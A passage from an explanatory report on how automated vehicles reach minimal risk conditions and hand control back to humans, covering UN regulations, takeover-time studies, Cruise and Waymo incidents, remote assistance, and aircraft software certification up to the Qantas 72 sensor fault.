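At a meeting in July, delegates also removed provisions on the chosen stopping place from the guidance on failed MRCs. One example of a failure in the revised wording is an ADS that does not reach a safe state in the way its maker described in the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group deferred cases in which the stopping place may have contributed to a collision before the vehicle moved away. The guidance will therefore not settle whether the car stopped on the motorway failed by choosing that place if a van hits it.

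The July wording gives the maker a lot of influence over its own test. If the safety case describes stopping in lane as the response to a failed camera, a car that stops in lane counts as behaving correctly. The main protection against a weak response is the assessor's review of the safety case before approval.

Canada proposed a modest improvement in September. It would replace "end states" with "possible vehicle resting positions", give stopping in lane, on the shoulder and in a parking spot as examples, and require the ADS to select an MRC as well as try to reach it. The requirement to select is important because a car that always brakes in its lane makes no selection. A manufacturer would have to show that its car evaluates the alternatives.

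Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council also want a vehicle with a fallback user to go straight to an MRC if there isn't enough time for a safe handover. A paper from the United Kingdom lists open questions, including how to define an MRC, how to assess its risk and what the vehicle and its maker must do afterwards. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper also lists collisions, faults, ODD exits, failed handovers and a remote command to stop as events that can lead to an MRC. A rule written for one of these events, such as a sensor fault, may be wrong for another, such as a collision.

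The guidance went to WP.29 in November 2026 with these questions still open, and the group responsible for the next phase first meets in The Hague on 7 December. For now, a maker must choose and defend its own end states. Three incidents in California show how that choice can go wrong. Neither the European nor the UN rules applied to the vehicles involved, but the rules are useful for assessing the incidents.

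### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car began braking but hit her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Exponent's analysis, published with the law firm's report in January 2024, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. A wide-angle camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them as part of a person. The ADS therefore behaved as if another vehicle had bumped the car, and pulled over to get out of traffic.

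Pulling over would be sensible after most minor collisions, because a car on the shoulder is usually safer than one in a traffic lane. Many drivers learn to do the same. Cruise's designers had chosen what looked like the better place to stop, but the car injured someone by trying to reach it.

The usual definition of an MRC is of little help here because it refers to reducing the risk of a crash, and the crash had already happened. After a crash, the European Commission requires the ADS to aim to stop and then "aim to perform a Minimal risk Manoeuvre". Read literally, that roughly describes what the Cruise car did. The Commission also requires the ADS to give the highest priority to protecting human life, which should rule out moving a car with a person under it, but only if the car has detected the person.

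Another of the Commission's provisions is safer in this respect. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, an operator may ask the stationary vehicle to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, so a person decides whether it moves again. A remote operator might have seen the legs through the Cruise car's cameras, but only if they had time to look before approving the move.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because regulators believed the company had not told them everything about the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to update their software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise estimated that such a collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To find a case that rare, a maker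 has to consider what could be under, behind or beside the car each time it moves off.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and some stayed there long enough to add to the congestion.

The cars detected that the traffic lights were out. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post published three days later, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm its decision before going ahead. The outage produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and the cars waited.

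Suppose 600 cars each ask for remote help once an hour and each answer takes a minute. Ten remote workers can just keep up if they work without a break. If a power cut makes every car ask once every six minutes, the company needs 100 workers. With only ten, the queue keeps growing. Cars that share no faulty part can all be left waiting because they depend on the same workers.

A car waiting for an answer has not necessarily reached an MRC, because it is still driving and is meant to continue. Rules about end states may therefore never apply to it, however long it blocks the road. UN Regulation 185's requirement not to disrupt traffic unreasonably is more relevant. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of British guidance from April 2026, ordinary behaviour such as slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn does not violate this requirement, even if others have to adapt. The summary gives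 no time limit, but pausing for a few seconds at a dark signal would surely be acceptable, while blocking a lane for several minutes probably would not.

In an October 2026 paper, the United Kingdom distinguished remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the ADS keeps driving, from remote driving, in which the person takes over the driving task. The paper suggested possible new requirements for what an ADS should do "when expected remote support is not provided", in the words of GlobalAutoRegs. A sensible requirement for Waymo's cars might have been to wait a set time for confirmation, then either cross cautiously without it or turn off and park.

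Waymo suspended its service during the outage and told cars to pull over and park so it could return them to depots in stages. Afterwards it said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it was operating on a smaller scale. It said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and would improve its emergency planning. These changes are reasonable for traffic light failures, but a flood or an earthquake could still produce a surge of a different kind of request, so the company also has to plan for cars getting a slow answer or none.

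### Waymo's construction closures of 2026

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

These cars did not stop when they should have. They either failed to recognise the closure or detected parts of it, such as cones and parked vehicles, without identifying the road as closed. The car that tried to pass the patrol cars had evidently detected something in its way. It may have treated them as slow or badly parked vehicles and looked for a gap, which would be appropriate at a breakdown but not at a police roadblock.

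This can happen without a sensor failure. An ADS starts a fallback only when it determines that it cannot continue. If it perceives a gap, it has no basis for that determination, so even a well-designed manoeuvre to the shoulder is not triggered.

The European Commission requires an ADS to detect and respond to roadworks, road safety officers and police in normal driving. Under British guidance for Regulation 185, the ADS needs strategies for responding to instructions such as to pull over, give way, avoid a particular road or not overtake. Officers may give these instructions through lights, sirens, recorded messages or written signs, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The manufacturer may rely partly on remote staff, or let an officer drive the vehicle. A patrol car parked across a lane with its lights flashing also counts as an instruction, even if the officer doesn't look at the approaching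 taxi.

Stopping could still have been dangerous, because a car that halts just before the cones may stand in fast traffic, and one that halts beyond them may be in the path of workers and machinery. If the closure leaves an exit open, taking it is usually best. If officers are holding the traffic, the car should wait behind the other vehicles, and this wait is neither a failure nor a minimal risk condition (MRC).

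Waymo said that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026 but kept its cars running on city streets. In the same period, it published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is strong evidence about Waymo's driving overall, but not about how its cars handle closed freeways. The maker of the motorway car would need to test closures separately, with different layouts of cones, signs and patrol cars, and check each time whether the car stops, leaves or looks for a way through.

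## Handing control back to a human

A Level 3 car has to stop by itself only if its fallback user fails to take over. To take over, the user has to notice the request, put down a phone or a book, look at the road, work out what the traffic is doing and start steering. Meanwhile, the system has to determine when it can safely give up control.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed rules for the handover in Level 3 motorway systems and calls the request to take over a "transition demand".

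### Checking that someone is available

The self-driving system may switch on only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and is available to take over. The data recorder that logs whether the driver or the system was driving must also be working.

After that, the system must keep confirming that the driver could respond. The regulation gives blinking, eye closure, deliberate head or body movements, and use of a control that only the driver can reach as examples of evidence. At least two such signs must each have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise, the system must warn the driver immediately, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. Unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than one second triggers a takeover request directly.

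Suppose, under these limits, that the driver falls asleep just after passing both checks. The system may need 30 seconds to detect this, may warn for another 15, and then normally waits at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over. The motorway car can therefore travel for 55 seconds, or about 1.5 kilometres, before it begins to stop.

That is tolerable while the ADS is driving normally, but much worse if the front camera fails 20 seconds after the driver nods off. The system still counts the driver as available, so its request to take over goes to someone who first has to wake up. A maker can choose a shorter interval, but a system that reacts to every long blink or downward glance will produce false warnings, and annoyed drivers may look for ways to get around it. The regulation leaves the maker to justify its choice of signs and intervals with documented evidence.

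Being available is a much weaker condition than paying attention. A person absorbed in a film can blink and move normally, and so pass every availability check.

### The request and the ten-second wait

If nobody responds, the handover at 100 km/h runs as follows:

| Time after the request | Distance travelled | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 m | Shows a visual signal, adds a sound or a vibration, and suspends non-driving activities on the car's own displays |
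| 4 seconds at the latest | 111 m | Escalates the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | 278 m | Starts the stopping manoeuvre |
| About 17 seconds | 374 m | Reaches a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² from the tenth second |

During the wait, the ADS may slow down but is not normally allowed to stop. Slowing early often helps because it gives the driver a simpler situation to take over and shortens the stop if nobody does.

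The ten-second minimum applies to the system and doesn't show that ten seconds are enough for a person. A separate provision requires the request to leave enough time for a safe transition, so a manufacturer whose own tests show that people need 15 seconds can't justify a ten-second wait by citing the minimum. The driver can still take over after the wait, while the car is braking.

The wait does not apply after a severe failure, such as a loss of power, but the maker must declare in advance which failures it treats this way. Even after such a failure, the system must aim to make a safe handover possible.

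Drivers can also set off a request themselves, by pressing a pedal or operating the indicator firmly enough to rule out an accident.

### What counts as taking over

A hand on the wheel is weak evidence that someone is ready to drive, because a startled person may grab the wheel while still looking at a phone. During a request to take over, the system may therefore switch off when the driver takes hold of the wheel only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head towards the driving task.

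The driver can also take over by steering firmly, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows, but the ADS continues to steer and prompts the driver to take over. The ADS also has an off switch, which must resist accidental use, and the car must make sure the driver has control of the steering when the ADS switches off.

The system may weaken or suppress a driver's input in one narrow case, when it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This would help if a startled driver jerked the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane. However, it only works if the car perceives the lorry correctly, and a perception fault may be the reason for the handover. A maker that uses this provision should show which sensors the decision relies on and what happens when each fails.

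Once the ADS switches off, the car must not automatically switch to a Level 2 function that keeps steering. Without this rule, a driver might believe the car was still holding its lane when it was not, or might never fully take over. The car is allowed to fade out small steering corrections, and emergency braking stays on.

### How long people take

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph to take over driving when there was no emergency. When they had nothing else to do, the median takeover time was 4.6 seconds, with a range of 2.0 to 25.8 seconds. When the same people were reading a magazine, the median rose to 6.1 seconds, with a range of 3.2 to 21.0 seconds.

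A ten-second wait would have been long enough for the typical driver in both conditions but too short for the slowest. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 700 metres in 25.8 seconds. The slow times do not prove that anyone needed that long, because there was no imminent danger and some drivers may have taken their time. A louder warning after four seconds would probably have hurried them.

Most other experiments produced shorter times. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, whose mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or doing a visual task.

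Practice effects are a reason to distrust the shorter takeover times. A volunteer in a simulator expects something to happen and may face several requests to take over in an hour, whereas the owner of a car that drives itself reliably on motorways might get the first unexpected request after six months.

The finding on handheld devices exposes a gap in Regulation 157. When the car issues a takeover request, it can blank its own screen but not a phone in the driver's hand. The driver must also find somewhere to put the phone, and a simulator task on a fixed screen would not measure the time that takes.

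Drivers get drowsy quickly when the car does the driving. *Asleep at the Automated Wheel* (Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, 2019) compared automated and manual driving in a simulator with 60 people. Those in the automated condition showed facial signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes, and several closed their eyes for long periods. Manual drivers showed similar signs only if they were short of sleep, and only after about 40 minutes.

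When asked to take over, sleep-deprived drivers took 3.2 seconds on average to switch off the automation, compared with 2.4 seconds for drivers whose fatigue came mainly from the long drive. The sleep-deprived drivers' times also varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.1 seconds compared with 0.9. About 30% of these drivers accounted for the slowdown. A maker who looked only at the averages would see a difference of 0.8 seconds and miss the people most likely to respond late.

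The study also gives a reason to allow some entertainment, since people with nothing to do become drowsy. But people who are busy with an activity have to stop it before they can take over. An undemanding activity on the car's own screen may be a reasonable compromise, because the car can end it.

### Driving well after the takeover

Speed of response is also a poor measure of safety. In *"Take Over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) warned simulator drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached the system's limit. Drivers with less time decided sooner but generally made worse decisions. If a manufacturer reported only reaction times, the shorter warning would look like the better design.

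Drivers take longer to regain steady steering than to put their hands back on the wheel. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. At 100 km/h, a car travels about a kilometre in that time, most of it after the ADS would have recorded a successful handover. Drivers did better when the automation switched off at regular, predictable times than when it switched off because they had been looking away.

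These studies used simulators, where nobody was in danger and the steering may have felt unfamiliar, so the exact figures might not carry over to a real motorway. The conclusion that people resume control before their driving has fully recovered is more reliable, so a manufacturer should measure lane position, braking and near misses for at least a minute after each test handover.

### Why the mean is the wrong basis for a limit

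Suppose two designs are each tested in 100 takeovers. With design A, every driver takes five seconds to take control. With design B, 90 drivers take four seconds and ten take 14. The mean is five seconds for both designs, but ten drivers using design B still have not taken control after ten seconds, whereas all those using design A have.

A time limit has to work for slow drivers, so the maker needs the whole distribution of takeover times. It can decide what proportion of late takeovers is acceptable, then find the time within which everyone else responds. Eriksson and Stanton also argued that designers should consider the range of times and not just the average. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and the spread tend to rise together, so adding a fixed safety margin to the mean is unreliable. A margin that works for alert drivers may be far too small for people who are reading or tired.

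The acceptable proportion of late takeovers depends on what happens when a driver responds late. If the car can reach an empty shoulder without help, one late takeover in a hundred may be tolerable. If it can only stop in a traffic lane, the same rate would leave many cars stopped in the path of fast traffic.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one takeover in 100 is late, a maker needs about 300 independent takeovers with none late. For one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. A sample of 26 people can reveal that some drivers are very slow, but it is too small to show how common such drivers are.

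According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 under which test users should reflect the people likely to use the system, and should not all be engineers. This is useful because a company's own engineers know what the warning sounds like and what to do next. The proposal also encouraged makers to explain their number of participants with calculations.

A longer wait means the car drives further with a known fault. If the motorway car waited 30 seconds after losing its camera, it would travel 833 metres. It is usually better to detect the problem earlier, slow down during the handover and improve how the car stops if the driver never responds.

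### Regulation 185 and the fallback user

UN Regulation 185 divides automated driving features into two types. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explanation by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, ADSF-1 features need a fallback user and ADSF-2 features do not. Before an ADSF-1 feature hands over control, it must verify that the fallback user is ready. If the user is unavailable or does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition (MRC).

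During the drafting of the guidance, SAE pointed out that an ADSF-2 feature can't rely on a person for its fallback, even if someone is sitting behind the wheel. The occupant of a Level 4 motorway car may therefore sleep. But the occupant might wake up and ask to drive, so the car can still need a handover procedure.

While a feature is on, the car must also give the user the information they need to take over. According to proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, it should do this continuously, for example through ambient lighting or a change in the dashboard's colour. A person who looks up in confusion should be able to see at once whether the car is driving itself.

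To complete a handover under the regulation, the user must be "suitably engaged", which means touching the steering wheel and looking at "the driving task relevant area". In May 2026 delegates proposed changing "a" area to "the" area, which matters because of the guidance proposed with it. GlobalAutoRegs lists the area's zones as the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Looking at one zone might be enough, or the user might need to look at several, depending on the feature and the situation.

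This leaves a lot to the judgement of the maker and the assessor. A glance at the speedometer might be acceptable on an empty road. If a lorry is coming alongside, that glance is almost no evidence that the driver has seen it. The maker would do better to require a look through the windscreen and at the relevant mirror.

A deeper weakness of gaze tracking is that it can show when someone isn't ready to take control but can't confirm that they are. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council argues that current eye tracking can't tell whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about something else. The council was criticising rules for driver assistance, where the human must supervise all the time, but the objection applies equally to a fallback user who has just looked up from a film.

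### The October 2026 proposals

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments for a UN meeting in Sydney on 6–9 October 2026. The table compares GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the amendments with the existing rules for Level 3 motorway systems.

| Part of the handover | Regulation 157 | Proposal for Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Escalate within 4 seconds and stay escalated until the request ends | Escalate if the user is not re-engaging within an expected time, and ease off once they are |
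| Entertainment | Suspend it on the car's displays at the request | Suspend activities that the car provides or enables only because it is driving itself |
| Transfer of control | The system switches off once the driver meets the conditions | The ADS gradually reduces its control as the user takes over, and may increase it again if the car becomes unsafe |
| Too little time | The car may stop at once after a severe failure | The car must fall back to an MRC and not attempt a handover |
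| No suitable response | The car stops, normally after at least 10 seconds | The car falls back to an MRC when the time available has expired |

There is a strong case for requiring the car to stop itself when time is short. In the earlier example, the motorway car loses its forward perception while a van two seconds ahead brakes hard. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, nobody who was reading took over in less than three seconds, so asking the driver to take over in that situation would mainly transfer the blame. An alert driver might steer around the van better than the car can brake behind it without forward perception. The maker can largely address this by starting the stop at once and letting an attentive driver intervene during it, as Regulation 157 already permits.

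Gradual transfer is consistent with evidence that drivers take much longer to recover their steering ability than to put their hands back on the wheel. On a bend, an ADS that released the wheel instantly could leave the driver too little time to find the right steering angle. With gradual transfer, the ADS would reduce its steering input as the driver took over, and increase it again if the car began to drift.

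The drawback is a period in which the human and the system are both steering. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, states that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is performing the driving task. Under the proposal, the system would have to maintain safe control until the handover is complete, which suggests that completion is a sensible point for legal responsibility to pass. The car would still need to tell the driver clearly when that moment comes, and record it.

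The proposal on entertainment would not affect music or navigation, which drivers may use anyway. It also would not cover phones or paperbacks, so the problem of handheld devices would remain as it is under Regulation 157.

The sponsors also want to change what "suitably engaged" means. Instead of having to touch the steering wheel, a user would have to be physically able to operate the controls, which a person in a reclined seat is not. The user's gaze could cover several relevant areas, and the user would have to have responded appropriately to the transfer of control. The last condition is the most valuable because it tests what someone does and not only where they look, but it is also the vaguest. A small steering correction is an appropriate response on a curve, but on a straight, empty road the right response may be to do almost nothing.

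Another amendment concerns when the handover begins, which the current text does not clearly define. The car could tell the user to prepare for the end of the motorway in 2 kilometres without formally starting the procedure. At 100 km/h that gives 72 seconds' notice, and Merat and colleagues' results suggest that people drive better when they expect the handover. The formal warnings would still have to follow, so a manufacturer could not treat a quiet dashboard message as a complete takeover request.

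The sponsors also fear that the current text could be read as requiring the ADS to start a handover whenever the user asks, even if the user is in no state to drive. For an ADSF-2 feature, the amendment would allow the handover to start only if the ADS can assess that the user is available to drive. A passenger who wakes up and presses the button at 100 km/h might then have to wait. If a handover the user requested fails, the car could go back to driving itself instead of stopping, but it would have to tell the user promptly and explain why.

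### How manufacturers have responded

Carmakers and their suppliers have said little in public about these amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' list of papers for the October session includes none from OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, or from CLEPA, which represents European suppliers.

OICA and CLEPA had both welcomed the regulation itself. OICA's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the industry was satisfied with the outcome and wanted further harmonisation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) praised the text as "outcome-oriented" and "strictly technology-neutral".

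Those statements predate the amendments, so they are only a rough guide to what the industry will accept. Companies that value technology neutrality may well like the proposal to stop requiring contact with the steering wheel, which would suit a car with unconventional controls. They have more reason to resist detailed rules on vibrations and escalating sounds. The UN group that will consider the amendments decides by consensus and has about two years left, so makers have plenty of time to object. A maker designing a car now can adopt most of the proposals voluntarily, since only the change to steering-wheel contact obviously conflicts with the adopted text.

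### Remote assistance

A Level 4 car has no fallback user, but it may have someone in an office who can help. The British paper that separates remote assistance from remote driving has four categories in all, which GlobalAutoRegs describes:

| Category | What the remote person does | Who is driving? |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet management | Observes vehicles | The ADS |
| Assistance | Supplies information | The ADS |
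| Driving | Performs the driving task | The remote person |
| Termination | Disables automated features until someone lifts the command | Nobody, once the vehicle has stopped |

Suppose the motorway car meets cones that block its lane but leave the shoulder open. A remote assistant could confirm that the shoulder is a temporary lane, but could not steer the car without becoming its driver. The ADS would still have to choose the car's speed, watch for workers and stay stopped if someone stepped in front of the car.

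A car depends more on its connection when a remote driver controls it than when a remote assistant only advises it. If video and commands together take half a second, the motorway car travels 14 metres before a remote driver's reaction reaches it. The remote driver also feels no vibration or sideways force, and sees only what the cameras show. The same delay hardly matters when an assistant is answering a question about cones, provided the car is waiting somewhere safe.

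For the same reason, a remote driver is a poor substitute for a fallback user at motorway speed. A remote driver who has been watching other vehicles needs time to understand the scene, just as a person looking up from a magazine does. The fault that caused the request to take over may also have cut the video.

A remotely driven vehicle must be able to stop by itself if the link fails, because it has lost its driver. Under remote assistance, the ADS can continue without the link as long as it does not need an answer from the remote assistant. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, is stricter. It requires a technical supervisor, a person who can approve manoeuvres or switch the system off, and the vehicle must bring itself to an MRC if its radio link to that person breaks.

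The German rule is simple to test and protects against a car that nobody can reach. But if it applied to every short interruption, it could make a working car stop in a tunnel because the phone signal had gone. A maker needs to define how long an interruption must last to count as a lost connection, and choose routes with coverage good enough that such stops are rare.

Even a very good connection will fail often across a fleet. If 600 cars each ask for help once an hour, they make 14,400 requests a day. If the link works 99.9% of the time, about 14 of those requests will go unanswered. The maker should treat a missing answer as an ordinary event and set a time limit for each type of request.

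Regulators have yet to write most of the rules for this. Delegates had not settled what priority to give remote assistance when they met in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Wrap-up of the 19th (February 2026) session* (2026). The British paper proposes agreeing on the categories and definitions before adding any requirements. That order is slow but reasonable, because a limit on connection delay that suits remote driving would be needlessly strict for someone remotely answering a question about traffic cones.

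The United Kingdom also noted that the regulation does not provide for recording a remote termination. Without such a record, an investigator might be unable to tell whether a fault or a command had stopped a car in a motorway lane. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission has proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. One example is a network outage, which can cut off hundreds of cars at once and prevent the company from telling them where to park.

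## How aircraft software is certified and how it handles faulty sensors

Airliners have handed control back to pilots after sensor faults for decades, and investigators have recorded in detail how some of those handovers went wrong. The certification rules for aircraft software are older and stricter than those for cars. An aircraft maker must start from each failure that could endanger a flight and work down to individual lines of code.

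An airliner may have a function that lowers its nose to prevent a stall. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Lowering the nose reduces this angle. But if a faulty sensor reports a steep angle during normal flight, the function can push the aircraft towards the ground.

### Hazards and probability limits

The maker lists the ways each function could fail and rates the worst effect of each failure. For large aeroplanes, section 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations limits how likely the serious failures may be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration on complying with that section, gives these figures:

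| Category | Example of the effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

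An unwanted nose-down command could be catastrophic just after take-off but might be only hazardous at 37,000 feet, where the crew has room to recover.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours comes from. The aim is for system failures to cause fewer than one fatal accident in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause such an accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. The figure of 100 is an assumption, and a modern aircraft may have more.

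Besides meeting the numerical limit, the FAA requires the maker to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the failure would not be catastrophic. A maker therefore can't justify relying on one angle-of-attack sensor by calculating that it fails only once in ten billion hours. The FAA allows very narrow exceptions, such as a failure so physically implausible that nobody expects it to happen. ISO 26262, by contrast, limits the rate of dangerous single failures in a car's hardware but does not ban them.

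The ban is sensible because a calculated failure rate can be badly wrong if engineers overlooked a way for the sensor to fail. A second, independent sensor gives some protection even against a failure nobody predicted.

### Development assurance levels

Limits on the probability of failure suit hardware, which breaks at roughly measurable rates. Software doesn't wear out, but an error in it will cause the same failure every time the same conditions arise, and nobody can reliably calculate how often that will be. Aviation authorities therefore assess how carefully the maker developed the software.

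Two companion documents from SAE International, ARP4754B on developing aircraft systems and ARP4761A on assessing their safety, describe how to assign a Development Assurance Level (DAL) based on a hazard. The worst effect of an error sets the level, from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect. The main software standard, DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, lists the objectives that developers must meet at each level.

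| DAL | Worst effect of an error | Objectives in DO-178C | Objectives that need an independent check | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

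Levels A and B have almost the same objectives, but level A requires far more independent checks, which are checks by someone other than the author. The number of objectives drops most between levels C and D, because level D does not require a review of the detailed design or the code.

A maker can lower some levels by using independent functions. If a catastrophe would require errors in two of them, the maker may develop both to level B, or one to level A and the other to at least level C. This is stricter than splitting an ASIL in a car, where the second element may have no safety rating.

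A DAL is not a failure rate. DO-178C provides no way to calculate how often software will fail, so meeting Level A does not prove that software fails less than once in a billion hours. The case for the standard rests on experience, since airliners have flown for decades with very few accidents that investigators have traced to coding errors.

### Requirements and coverage

DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement down to the code and tests, and each piece of code back up to a requirement. For the anti-stall function, the chain might look like this:

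- The aircraft must not lower its nose because one sensor is faulty.
- The software must reject an angle-of-attack sensor that disagrees with the other two for more than one second.
- The software compares the sensors every 40 milliseconds and rejects one after more than 25 consecutive disagreements.
- One test supplies 25 disagreements and expects the software to keep the sensor. Another supplies 26 and expects a rejection.

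Developers trace each requirement down to the code to show that none was forgotten. They also trace the code back up to find any that no requirement calls for, which they must remove or justify. Engineers cannot trace requirements this way in a neural network, because they cannot identify which numbers inside it implement a particular requirement.

Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At level A, they must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

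The Airbus A330 provides a good example. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, one of its protections lowers the nose at once if the angle of attack is too high and the aircraft is more than 500 feet above the ground. Closer to the ground, the high reading must last for two seconds. A simplified version of the decision is:

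lower the nose if A and (B or C)

Here A means that the angle is too high, B that the aircraft is above 500 feet, and C that the high reading has lasted two seconds. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A: angle too high | B: above 500 feet | C: lasted two seconds | Lower the nose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
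| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C. A decision with ten independent conditions would need at least 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

Suppose a programmer typed two minutes instead of two seconds. Test 1 alone would exercise the nose-down command, which is all level C requires. Tests 1 and 2 would produce both outcomes, which is enough for level B. Neither set would reveal the mistake, but Test 4 would, because the aircraft would fail to lower its nose after two seconds.

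MC/DC measures only how thoroughly tests exercise the existing code. If nobody wrote a requirement for a dangerous situation, the software can pass every test with full coverage and still behave dangerously when that situation arises.

### Voting and control laws

The A330 has three air data units, each with its own sensors. For most measurements, its flight computers use the middle of the three values. In an example from the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, ice in an airspeed probe makes a true speed of 272 knots appear as 97. If the three units report 272, 274 and 97 knots, the middle value is still 272. An average would be 214, which is dangerously wrong.

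Voting fails if two sensors go wrong in the same way. If the sensors read 97, 99 and 272 knots and only 272 is correct, voting still selects the middle value, 99. The A330 therefore also checks whether the selected speed has dropped by more than 30 knots in one second, which would be implausible in normal flight.

The A330's flight computers also check themselves. There are three primary computers and two secondary ones with different hardware and software. Each has a command channel and a monitoring channel, which do the same calculations separately. If their results differ by too much for too long, that computer stops performing the affected task and another takes over.

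When the computers can no longer trust their data, they switch to a simpler set of rules for turning the pilot's movements into movements of the control surfaces. Airbus calls these sets "laws":

| Law | What the sidestick does | Protection against a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Requests a manoeuvre, within limits the computers enforce | The computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls fully back |
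| Alternate | Requests a similar manoeuvre, with fewer limits | A warning only |
| Direct | Moves the control surfaces directly | A warning only |

This is a sensible way to degrade because the aircraft stays controllable without the lost data. But the pilots lose the protection when their instruments are least reliable. Three events show how voting, simpler control laws and human backup performed in practice.

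### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, an A330 operating Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its air data units began sending brief, wildly wrong values. Two minutes later, the flight computers abruptly lowered the nose, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. This dive and another on the same flight injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

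The other two units worked correctly, so using the middle of the three values should have protected the aircraft. The computers did not do this for the angle of attack because two of the sensors were close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, those two could outvote a correct sensor on the left. Airbus instead averaged the values from unit 1, on the left, and unit 2, on the right. If either differed too much from the middle value, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

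That worked for a single spike and for a sensor that stayed wrong. It failed if a second spike was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended:

| Time since the first spike began | Reading from unit 1 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 seconds | A spike shorter than one second | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, in a second spike | About 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |

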